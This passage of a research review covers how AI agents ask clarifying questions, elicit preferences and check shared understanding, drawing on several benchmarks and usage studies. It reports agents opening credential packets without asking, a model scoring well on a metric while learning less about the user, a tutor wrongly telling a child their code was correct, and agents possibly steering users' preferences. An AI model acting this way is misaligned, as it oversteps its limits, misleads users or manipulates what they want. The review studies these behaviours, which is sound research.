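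Asking more often didn't lead to more success. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, although GPT-5.2's questions were often more specific, such as whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal year or the calendar year. Other differences between the models could explain these results.

### Rules that nobody stated

Agents rarely ask about restrictions that the user hasn't mentioned. In AM-Bench (October 2026), Huang and colleagues looked for questions in all 20,160 runs. The ask rate depended heavily on what the request left out:

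| Type of information | Missing | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 31.8% | 13.2% |
| Context | 15.6% | 11.7% |
| Constraint | 4.9% | 5.8% |

The value-of-information formula may explain why the last row is so low. An agent assigns value to asking "may I open this file?" only if it gives some probability to the answer being no. If it never considers that the file might be off limits, it calculates no value in asking, however much harm opening the file would do.

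To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent would receive complete instructions whatever it asked. This assumption is generous, because a question about one detail seldom gets an answer about everything. Under it, the agent would have succeeded in about 65% of the runs in which it asked a question when a constraint was missing. But it asked so rarely that its questions would have prevented only about 4% of the avoidable failures.

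The models' average ask rates ranged from 6.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro (both 2026). Ask rates varied more between harnesses than between models, but nearly all of the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw, which had an unusually high rate of 26.6%. Without NullClaw, ask rates varied more between models.

The effect of a harness also depends on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) asked less in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). Huang and colleagues ran Codex, another harness, in a non-interactive mode with approval steps turned off, so its low ask rate may not reflect how it behaves when someone is there to answer.

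AM-Bench can fail an agent for breaking a rule that nobody stated, which may be unfair. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting and draft the invitation. The complete request forbids it to open protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool for fetching a packet carries a warning that it exposes credentials. Another version omits both the prohibition and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction and opens the packet fails.

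That seems unfair, since the user has invited the action that is scored as a failure. At least some of the failures in this condition show obedience more than a reluctance to ask. The scoring is easier to defend in other cases. In one comparison, an agent creating a storage bucket read a packet of root credentials in all three runs where the restriction was not stated. A careful employee would probably check before opening them, even if nobody had forbidden it. A fairer test would include only restrictions that a sensible person could guess from the situation.

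### The case against asking

Most benchmarks understate the burden of questions on users, because a simulated user never gets tired of answering. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) counts the unnecessary questions agents ask while booking flights, tables and other things for a scripted user. The user has standing rules that determine which questions are necessary, such as to ask before sharing two named personal details. A simple rule-based program that asked before every step succeeded every time but asked 2.12 unnecessary questions per booking. Another program succeeded every time without asking any unnecessary questions. A benchmark that scored only success would rate the two programs as equal.

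Liu also tested 17 open-weight models released between August 2025 and August 2026, with extended reasoning turned off or set low. The models that succeeded more often tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions (a correlation of −0.67). Gemma-4-31B had the highest success rate, 82%, and asked almost none. GLM-4.7-Flash asked 2.44 unnecessary questions per booking, did not ask a third of the necessary ones, and succeeded 33% of the time. Part of the correlation comes from very small models that repeat the same question until they run out of steps, but it is still −0.61 without the two worst.

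Many of these models evidently ask at the wrong moments. When the user had noted that a preference was undecided and that the agent should ask before booking, the models asked only 46% of the time. Making them ask more or less often overall did little to fix this. Liu tried two prompts on Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.5-9B (both 2026). Telling them not to bother the user lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points, and telling them to ask when unsure raised it by 3 or 4 points, which could have been chance.

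People also differ in how much they want an agent to ask, and one person's preference may vary with the situation or change over time. *Why Bother Me Again?* tests whether agents can learn these preferences from experience. Its four simulated users have personalities based on characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Over 99 sessions representing four months, they never state how they want the agent to behave and only react to what it does. A user might let the agent act alone at work but want to approve messages to family. Some change their minds after a mishap, such as the agent sending a message too soon.

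Agents learned little from these reactions. Those whose memory systems searched past conversations for relevant passages were no better at choosing the right behaviour than agents with no memory. Keeping notes in files helped, but the agents then applied preferences in the wrong settings, such as following a work preference in personal matters. Even when given the correct preference, agents often fell back on their usual behaviour. An agent like this will keep asking questions after the user has shown irritation at them.

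Interruptions take up people's time and break their concentration. In a 30-person study in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), participants often preferred an agent to hold back unrequested help until they had finished what they were doing, even when nothing else required the delay. Their trust also fell sharply after the agent once misjudged how far to go on its own, even though its work was correct, and later good behaviour didn't always restore it. The study examined offers of help, not clarifying questions, but its result on trust can also favour asking, since an agent can misjudge how far to go by acting without approval.

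Questions can intrude on privacy too. Dong and colleagues point out that an agent may need to ask about medical symptoms or personal tastes to clarify a request. They suggest that users should always be able to decline a question and tell the agent to go ahead.

### Questions from agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often an agent questions people in ordinary work, which tests with invented gaps in information can't show. It draws on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, its questions also increased faster than people's interruptions, and outnumbered them.

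Claude sorted the reasons for these stops and interruptions. The commonest were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
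| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were for clarification in the sense this literature usually uses, though offering a choice of approaches can also reveal a preference. Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections, and some of these may have answered questions that Claude Code should have asked. The number is unknown because nobody recorded what each request had left out. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it asks.

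Experienced users seem to prefer correcting the agent rather than approving each step. New users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. This makes sense when mistakes do little harm. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a person watching could catch a wrong assumption quickly.

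In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For most of the rest, a wrong guess means some rework, so asking first is less valuable. Asking is more valuable before the longest turns, because a wrong assumption at the start can waste most of an hour. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

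## Choosing questions that reveal what a person wants

An agent that decides to ask must then choose a question. Choosing questions to learn what a person wants is called preference elicitation, and it is older than language models. Recommendation systems, for example, use it with new customers whose tastes they have no record of.

In the classical method, the agent starts with a probability for each thing the person might want. It uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after every answer, and then picks the next question.

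### Measuring what a question reveals

To compare questions, the agent needs a measure of its own uncertainty. The usual one is entropy:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) × log₂ b(θ)

As in the formula for the value of information, θ is something the user might want and b(θ) is its probability. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty that the answer to a question will bring:

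EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y | q) × H(b_y)

As before, p(y | q) is the probability of answer y, and b_y denotes the agent's probabilities after hearing that answer. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the measure to work by Lindley in 1956.

Suppose an agent is booking a hotel for someone who wants either a quiet or a lively place, and either a bath or a shower. If the four combinations are equally likely, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking "Quiet or lively?" rules out two combinations whatever the answer. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the agent gains 1 bit of information.

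"Do you want a quiet place with a bath?" splits the four combinations into one and three. A "yes" has a probability of 1/4 and identifies the right combination. A "no" leaves three combinations, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. On average 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits remain, so this question gains only 0.81 bits. Two questions that each split the combinations evenly always identify the right one, while going through the combinations one by one takes 2.25 questions on average.

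This is a reason to ask general questions first. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues trained a model to ask about a person's favourite genre before asking about a particular artist. Most people will say no to any one artist, so that question splits people unevenly.

The calculations above assume that people answer accurately. If the traveller's answer to "quiet or lively?" is right only 90% of the time, the gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53. Picking the best question one step at a time can also be short-sighted. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that an agent sometimes has to begin with a question that reveals little in order to learn more later. For example, asking a traveller to open last year's booking reveals nothing about their tastes, but may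 enable them to answer the next question.

### Information that changes nothing

Now suppose every hotel on the agent's list has rooms with both a bath and a shower. Asking "Bath or shower?" still gains a full bit, because the answer halves the number of combinations. But the answer doesn't help the agent choose a hotel, since it will book the same one either way. Asking "Quiet or lively?" also gains one bit, and the answer determines which hotel the agent books.

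Expected information gain doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the agent's beliefs. For the same reason, it is easier to work out than the value of information, which requires the agent to estimate how good each hotel would be for each kind of traveller.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a similar point about the human judgments that developers collect to train language models. A person sees two responses and says which is better. Zhao and Jun choose pairs for which the range of plausible differences in quality includes zero, even if the range is narrow, because either response could still be the better one. Many other methods choose the pairs whose estimated difference is most uncertain, but even a wide range may lie entirely on one side of zero, in which case the better response is already clear.

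### Letting a language model write the questions

The classical method needs a list, made in advance, of the things a person might want. A language model can ask about things that nobody listed. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this using a method called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. GPT-4 (2023) questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their decisions about new cases. The decisions were about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

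GPT-4 had instructions to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, and it chose them without calculating probabilities. In one version it made up examples for the person to judge, in another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asked open questions. Other participants wrote a short description of their preferences instead. In all, 388 people took part.

Questioning led to better predictions than the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also accounted for speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in every subject, although the bread experiment was too small to be sure. People found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring.

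The written descriptions sometimes failed because people didn't know their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information about the person, though this may have been due to chance.

A model that chooses questions without calculating how informative they are can choose badly. In an example from *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024), GPT-3.5 got a positive answer, asked a follow-up that only extended the same question, and then repeated the follow-up word for word. A repeated question has an expected information gain of about zero. According to *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), earlier studies also found that language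 models asked poor questions in games of twenty questions.

One remedy is to divide the work between a language model and a Bayesian program. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) had a language model identify the features that might matter and a Bayesian program choose the most informative comparison. The language model then put that comparison into ordinary words. In their user studies, the combination did better than either a language model or a Bayesian method alone.

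### How much models find out by themselves

GATE's participants spent their five minutes answering questions. Models ask much less when they also have a problem to solve and can stop asking at any time. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025 on problems in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about the explanation. For example, one patient might want plain language and reassurance, while another might want precise medical terms.

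The researchers instructed the models to find out the user's preferences before answering and allowed them five turns. On average, the models asked between 1.4 and 1.5 questions. The researchers scored the answers on a scale where 0 means the answer suited the user no better than a generic one, and 100 means it suited them as well as if the model had known all their preferences from the start.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and subject (29%), the score was below zero, meaning the user would have been better off if the model hadn't asked questions and tried to personalise its answer. Li, Bose and colleagues think this happened because models changed things that were already fine. Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) had the highest average score, at about 23, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 (both 2025) averaged about −5 and −6.

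Asking more questions correlated with better scores (a correlation of 0.45). But when the researchers made models ask two, four or eight questions, the extra questions helped with social and common-sense problems and hurt with mathematics and science. The models also had trouble using preferences they were given. They solved 65.2% of the problems with no information about the user, 61.8% when they were told the user's preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask.

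PrefDisco covers only how to explain something. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a travel-planning test about what to book. The agent starts with the basic details of the trip and has up to 20 turns to question a simulated traveller, search for flights, hotels and so on, and recommend one option for each booking. When the agent asks about the right subject, the traveller reveals a preference, but only indirectly. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might say that they keep a tight schedule.

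| Model | Messages that asked about a real preference | Preferences found by asking | Bookings that fitted the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 28% | 24% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 29% | 24% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 24% | 26% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 24% | 19% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 11% | 13% | 21% |

The best of these models found about a quarter of the traveller's preferences, and at least 70% of their messages to the traveller were too vague or off topic. The same models were much better at searching, where 61 to 82% of their attempts were valid. Giving them more turns didn't reliably help, because longer conversations often became repetitive.

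In another version, the agent could recommend several options for each booking and was scored on the best one. GPT-4o's share of suitable bookings doubled to 73%, while the share of preferences it found by asking fell from 24% to 13%. Evidently, offering several options let it score well while knowing less about what the traveller wanted. A real traveller might accept a shortlist of hotels, but an agent that makes the booking has to choose one.

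### Learning what people tend to want

A good interviewer has some idea of which preferences go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, February 2026) presents CAPE, a method that learns this from data. "Cold start" means that the system has no record of the user.

CAPE first learns from the complete preferences of many simulated users which preferences tend to occur together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. For each new user, CAPE keeps a probability distribution over z, a summary of what kind of user this is, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule after each answer.

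It then checks each preference it hasn't asked about (at most 15) and asks about the one with the highest expected information gain about z. The researchers also tried a simpler rule, which picks the preference CAPE is least sure about, and used whichever rule worked better for each subject. Because z is linked to every preference, one answer also changes the predictions for preferences the user wasn't asked about. After five questions, CAPE predicts all the user's preferences and passes them to GPT-4.1 (2025), which writes the response.

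In one example, CAPE asks two people whether they like a conversational tone. One likes it very much, so CAPE next asks about humour. The other strongly dislikes it, so CAPE next asks about formal definitions. CAPE finds all three of each person's preferences.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four subjects from PrefDisco, with the same kind of scale from 0 (a generic response) to 100 (full knowledge of the user). They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B (2024), a small language model, which they told to ask informative questions. They also trained a copy of Llama by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the final response suited the user. A further method asked nothing and assumed that every user had average preferences:

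| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, told to ask | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Llama, after training | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for the trained Llama, though CAPE has only about 12,000 parameters and Llama has 8 billion. CAPE also adapted its questions more to users' answers. When two users answered the same question differently, its next question differed 39 to 62% of the time, compared with 0 to 28% for the trained Llama. In mathematics, the trained Llama asked everyone the same questions in the same order.

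The third row of the table shows that assuming average preferences scored 75.5 without asking anything, so CAPE's five questions added only about 5 points. The choice of questions mattered even less. In a test of CAPE's parts, five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between average preferences and full knowledge, and five random ones closed 21%. Most of CAPE's advantage over the untrained Llama therefore comes from data about what users usually want, which Llama didn't have.

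An agent with no such data can't use the method, and real people may vary more than these simulated ones, whose profiles came from language models. If so, the average would be a worse guess and questions would help more. CAPE also chooses from a fixed list of preferences, so it lacks the freedom that made GATE attractive. Still, the results suggest that a developer who has data on earlier users should give the agent a good default before trying to improve its questions.

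### People who don't know yet

All these methods assume that the person has an answer. But someone buying their first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), so they can't say what depth they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that an agent should help such a person construct a preference, and that asking a question often isn't enough to do this.

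They borrow a classification of product features from economics:

- People can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks.
- They need to see examples before they know what they like about an experience feature, such as the style of a neckline.
- They need an explanation before they can judge a credence feature, such as the difference between two fabrics.

The same feature can belong to different classes for different people. In a study of 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation about at least one of ten features. Participants went on to state a preference about a feature 85% of the time after asking for examples of it and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

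The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which agents recommend clothes, films or books to simulated shoppers. Each shopper has a target item but at first knows only a few of its features. The agent has five turns to talk, then does further research and writes a report on five items, from which the shopper picks one. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target. It can fail even if the target is in the report, because a shopper who has learned too little won't recognise it.

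Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had a complete list of the shopper's preferences, but 27.6% when it had to talk to the shopper. GPT-5.2 (2025) succeeded 57.0% of the time when simple questions could reveal every preference, but 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations. None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time with any type of product.

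GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two of the five turns and relied on its own research instead. It typically asked nine questions per conversation, but a fifth of them asked the shopper to confirm something they had already said, such as whether "mystery/thriller" was a firm requirement. The agent's instructions included a reminder that the shopper's attention was limited, which may have encouraged it to stop early.

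Stopping early didn't always hurt GPT-5.2. It had the best result of any model for clothes, at 56%, but reached only 21% for films and 6% for books. GPT-4.1-mini (2025), a weaker model that normally used all five turns, reached 46% for films and 20% for books. Films and books have many more features than clothes that shoppers can judge only from examples, so talking may matter more there.

All the models showed examples, but they tended to describe them by features the shopper already knew. They rarely explained a technical feature, even though their instructions summarised the three classes. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. The gain came from shoppers learning more about the examples, since the model was no better at asking questions.

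### Wishes that appear or have to change

Preferences can also change during a task. *ACCORD* (August 2026) tests four kinds of preference in online shopping and travel booking. Two kinds are unstated, one firm and one flexible. A third is impossible to satisfy, such as a colour that is out of stock, so the agent must discover this and agree on an alternative with the user. The fourth kind, triggered preferences, appears only when the agent mentions something. For example, a runner may realise that they want shoes with carbon-fibre plates only after the agent shows them a pair.

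The simulated user gives a full or partial score for each preference, with 1 meaning complete satisfaction. These are the average scores for the two strongest models overall, both from 2025, on tasks they completed:

| Kind of preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | GPT-5.1, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
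| Flexible and unstated | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Impossible to satisfy | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because the user gives some credit even when the agent misses them. The table shows triggered preferences to be the hardest kind only in shopping, although the paper calls them the hardest throughout. In travel, impossible preferences were about as hard. The shopping figures are also based on only about 35 triggered preferences, some of them odd. For example, one simulated user wants protein powder in a tub of exactly 19 servings, but says so only if the agent mentions that number.

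The travel agents chose from about 14 options per booking, one of which matched all of the user's preferences. An agent that learned enough about the other preferences could choose that option without uncovering the triggered preference. This is much less likely in the shop, which has more than a million products.

In the shopping tasks, Claude sent the user 2.2 messages on average and GPT-5.1 sent 3.2, out of 20 allowed. The researchers also had the agents state, before each step, whether they had any doubts to raise with the user. In the travel tasks, this increased Claude's messages from 4.5 to 7.5, but its overall score stayed at about 0.81 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) asked so many questions that it completed only 57% of its travel tasks, down from 100%. Thinking about doubts is of limited use with triggered preferences, because the preference doesn't exist until the agent mentions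 the carbon-fibre plates.

### Ask, relax or act

An agent that faces an impossible wish shouldn't ask the person for more detail about it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, published in October, set out when an agent should ask, when it should propose relaxing a requirement, and when it should go ahead. Suppose someone is choosing a flat and hasn't said whether rent or travel time matters more:

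- If one flat is both the cheapest and the closest to work, the agent should take it without asking.
- If the cheapest flat and the closest flat are different, the agent should ask which matters more.
- If no flat meets the person's limits on rent and travel time, the agent should propose the smallest change to those limits that would make a choice possible.

More formally, let Γ(p) be the set of acceptable actions if the person's preferences are p. The agent should act if a single action belongs to Γ(p) for every p that fits what the person has said. The question about the bath and shower failed this test. The test needs no probabilities, but it doesn't account for the burden of asking, so an agent that followed it strictly would ask about even a tiny difference.

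The researchers wrote 4,320 puzzles about flats, meetings and other choices. In half of them the model should have acted, and in the other half it should have asked or proposed a change. GPT-6 Astra (2026) made the right decision 92.6% of the time, with 303 errors (14%) in the first half and 18 (under 1%) in the second. Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) also made more errors when it should have acted, with 468 (22%) in the first half and 83 (4%) in the second.

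These models asked too many questions, whereas the agents in UserBench and PrefDisco asked too few, probably because the missing information was easier to notice in the puzzles. The puzzles list the options and show clearly which comparison is missing, so the model only has to judge whether it matters. A traveller who doesn't mention direct flights gives the agent no sign that a preference is missing. The models are also newer, but a model that asks needless questions about visible gaps could still overlook hidden ones.

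The researchers reduced the errors by changing what they asked the models to write. On half of the puzzles, the models had to give evidence for each decision, such as the best action under each possible preference. This requirement and a clearer answer format together raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 92.6% to 97.6% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 85.7% to 94.2%. The format alone produced between two-fifths and three-fifths of the improvement. Writing out the best action under each preference makes a needless question easy to spot, because the action is the same every time.

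### Helping someone decide, or deciding for them

If people form preferences from what an agent shows and tells them, the agent can influence what they want. When an agent selling boots explains lug depth but never mentions weight, its customers will probably care about lug depth. The agent needn't say anything false, and customers may sincerely report the preference as their own. A shop would have reason to make its agent explain the features of its most profitable boots.

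The pressure could also come from training. Li, Tamkin and colleagues mention earlier research on machine-learning systems that shift people's behaviour to make it easier to predict. An agent rewarded for predicting a user's choices could improve its score by learning more about the user or by nudging them towards a simple, predictable choice.

The GATE experiment checked for such influence by comparing the final judgments of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a description, and found no shift. This suggests that five minutes of neutral questions may not shift people's judgments. But the check compared groups, so it could have missed changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. GPT-4 was also not set up to sell anything, and it mostly asked about views that people could already express.

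The newer benchmarks can't detect steering. In CoShop, the shopper's preferences come from an item that a real person bought or rated highly, so the "constructed" preference exists from the start and the agent only reveals it. AcCoRD's triggered preferences are also fixed in advance. Showing different examples to a simulated shopper of this kind can't change which item it wants, though it might change what a real shopper wants.

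The sweater study used real people, but it counted any preference they stated after seeing examples or an explanation. To find out how much an agent steers people, researchers could show different shoppers randomly chosen examples, see whether their preferences follow the examples, and ask them a few weeks later whether they are happy with what they bought.

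## Checking what a listener knows or believes

An agent that explains or advises needs to know what its listener believes. Suppose two people with high blood pressure keep skipping their tablets. Ana feels well and believes she needs them only on days when she feels ill. Ben believes they are addictive. Telling them that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms might change Ana's mind, but it wouldn't address Ben's worry. Both want to stay healthy, so asking about their preferences wouldn't reveal this difference in their beliefs.

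### Conversational grounding

People usually check, as they talk, that they understand each other well enough to go on. This process is called conversational grounding, and Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out the idea in 1991. The knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that speakers share are their common ground. They may ask a clarifying question ("Do you mean the white tablets?"), acknowledge what they heard ("Got it") or correct a misunderstanding ("No, the ones for my heart").

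In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), including Brennan, explain that people put only as much effort into grounding as their purpose requires. For example, air traffic controllers need to understand a pilot perfectly, while strangers chatting in a checkout queue hardly need to understand each other at all.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that grounding doesn't make anyone right. If Ben explains his fear and his doctor shows that she has understood it, they have common ground about what Ben believes, but the belief is still false.

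### How often people and models check

The first large comparison put a model in a person's place. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 conversations in which one person acted as the expert: a supporter, a teacher or a fundraiser. At each point where the expert had spoken, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the messages. A clarifying question checks something already said ("Oh, like a head girl?"), while a follow-up seeks more ("Are you happy about the new position?"). The figures are shares of the expert's messages:

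| Conversations | Follow-ups, people | Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions, people | Clarifying questions, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 also asked follow-up questions at different points than the original supporters did. In the emotional support conversations, its agreement with them was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second group of people reached only 0.36, so there is often more than one good moment to ask. The study linked part of the shortfall to training on preference ratings, but GPT-3.5 is now too old for the results to be much evidence about current models.

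Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied records of real use. Two of their three datasets, WildChat and Bing Chat, contain people's conversations with OpenAI models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. The researchers report that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up.

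Those ratios compare assistants with the users they were talking to, who have a different role in the conversation. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, but the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of theirs. We therefore can't use the ratios to estimate how much more often a person would have asked in the model's place. The matching 2% rates don't show that people and models are equally good at checking either, because the tasks differ between datasets.

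Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models, compared with 3% with human assistants. Models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. In WildChat, users were trying to fix a misunderstanding in 12% of opening turns, and after one such turn there was a 30% chance that they would do so again in the next. Hard requests may partly explain this increase, since they would cause trouble at every turn.

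The same team built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Depending on the request, the model should ask a clarifying question, ask a follow-up question or answer without asking anything. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, had an average accuracy of about 23%, compared with 33% for random choice. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was.

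The 2% figure means that these models hardly ever asked, but the test probably overstates how often they should have. A small model labelled which requests needed a question by predicting how the user would continue, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance (0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5). The researchers kept its most confident correct predictions, but some of the requests labelled as needing a question are still odd. One is for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion, and it isn't obvious what the model should ask.

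### Confirmation without common ground

A later model, GPT-5.2 (2025), did the opposite. Zeng and colleagues had pairs match pictures of baskets that have no obvious names. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to pick them out from 16. Each pair did this for four rounds, with the same baskets in a new order each time. Either partner could be a person or GPT-5.2, and both could type as many messages as they liked.

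Pairs of people improved their accuracy from 80% to over 90% while using fewer words. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket and kept using the name. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked, and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Some people tried asking it clarifying questions and gave up.

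As a matcher, GPT-5.2 confirmed constantly. It repeated whole descriptions where a person would type "got it", and in some sessions it ended every turn with a confirmation question. It would have scored very well on a measure of how often models ask, but *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cautions that models trained on human conversation may produce such signals without any shared understanding.

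Some of the decline may have happened simply because GPT-5.2 lost track of the baskets. The researchers had turned off its extended reasoning so that it would reply quickly. In small follow-up trials between two copies of the model, accuracy in the last round was 92 to 100% with reasoning on, compared with 77% without it. This evidence is weak, because they ran each trial at most twice.

Agents with long-term memory can also be wrong about what the user has agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches. One user accepts and another changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the user who accepted and ask the one who didn't.

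The researchers gave credit only when an agent got both cases right. They tested four small models from 2026, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash, with several memory systems, and the best combinations scored 23%. Agents that had the full conversation history scored only 3 to 14%, so lost memories can't fully explain the low scores. Explicitly stating which proposals the user had accepted raised Qwen's score from 9% to 34%.

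These low scores don't mean that agents usually overstepped. With one memory system, Qwen failed 87% of the pairs but carried out ignored proposals only 26% of the time, so most of its failures must have been of other kinds, such as hesitating over something the user had already accepted.

### Diagnosing a student's misconception

Teachers often have to find out which mistaken belief caused an error. A pupil who works out 2 + 3 × 4 as 20 may believe that calculations always go from left to right, or that addition comes before multiplication. The teacher can find out which by asking the pupil to work out 4 × 2 + 3, because going from left to right gives the correct answer, 11, while adding first gives 20.

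A tutor who assumes that a pupil was adding before multiplying might explain the rule and check with 4 × 2 + 3. A pupil who still works from left to right will pass, because that method also gives the correct answer, 11. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) proposes a way of choosing follow-up problems that distinguish between such beliefs in algebra. It does not settle whether this helps pupils learn.

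General-purpose models seldom check what a person knows before helping. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini (2024) gave to students on a university AI course in 2024 and 2025. The model's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. It explained an approach or supplied a full solution in over 95% of replies, and prompted the student to reason in 2%. The students were doing assignments and often wanted the solution, so these figures describe the model's default behavior rather than how well it could teach.

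A tutor also has to notice a mistake before diagnosing it. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) studied children who shared their screens with Google's Gemini while programming in Scratch, a visual language for beginners. Gemini gave 555 classroom replies when there was an error to find, and it missed the error in 371 of them, or about two-thirds. In one reply, it told a child that some blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't.

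Noticing a mistake is a different skill from identifying the belief behind it. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on both. Mistral-7B (2023) was the best at judging whether a student's latest answer was wrong, in a set that mixed right and wrong answers. But it was the worst at picking the misconception from a list of 55, and never exceeded 26%. Qwen3.5-9B (2026) was the best at that, with 55%.

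The researchers then had models tutor simulated students, and sometimes gave the tutor a deliberately wrong diagnosis. The students did about as well as when the diagnosis was right. The researchers interpret this to mean that the tutors ignored the diagnosis, and they may be right. But the students may also have been so easy to teach that any sensible explanation worked, in which case a wrong diagnosis would do no harm. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) argues that a realistic simulated student should give up a misconception only when the feedback addresses it.

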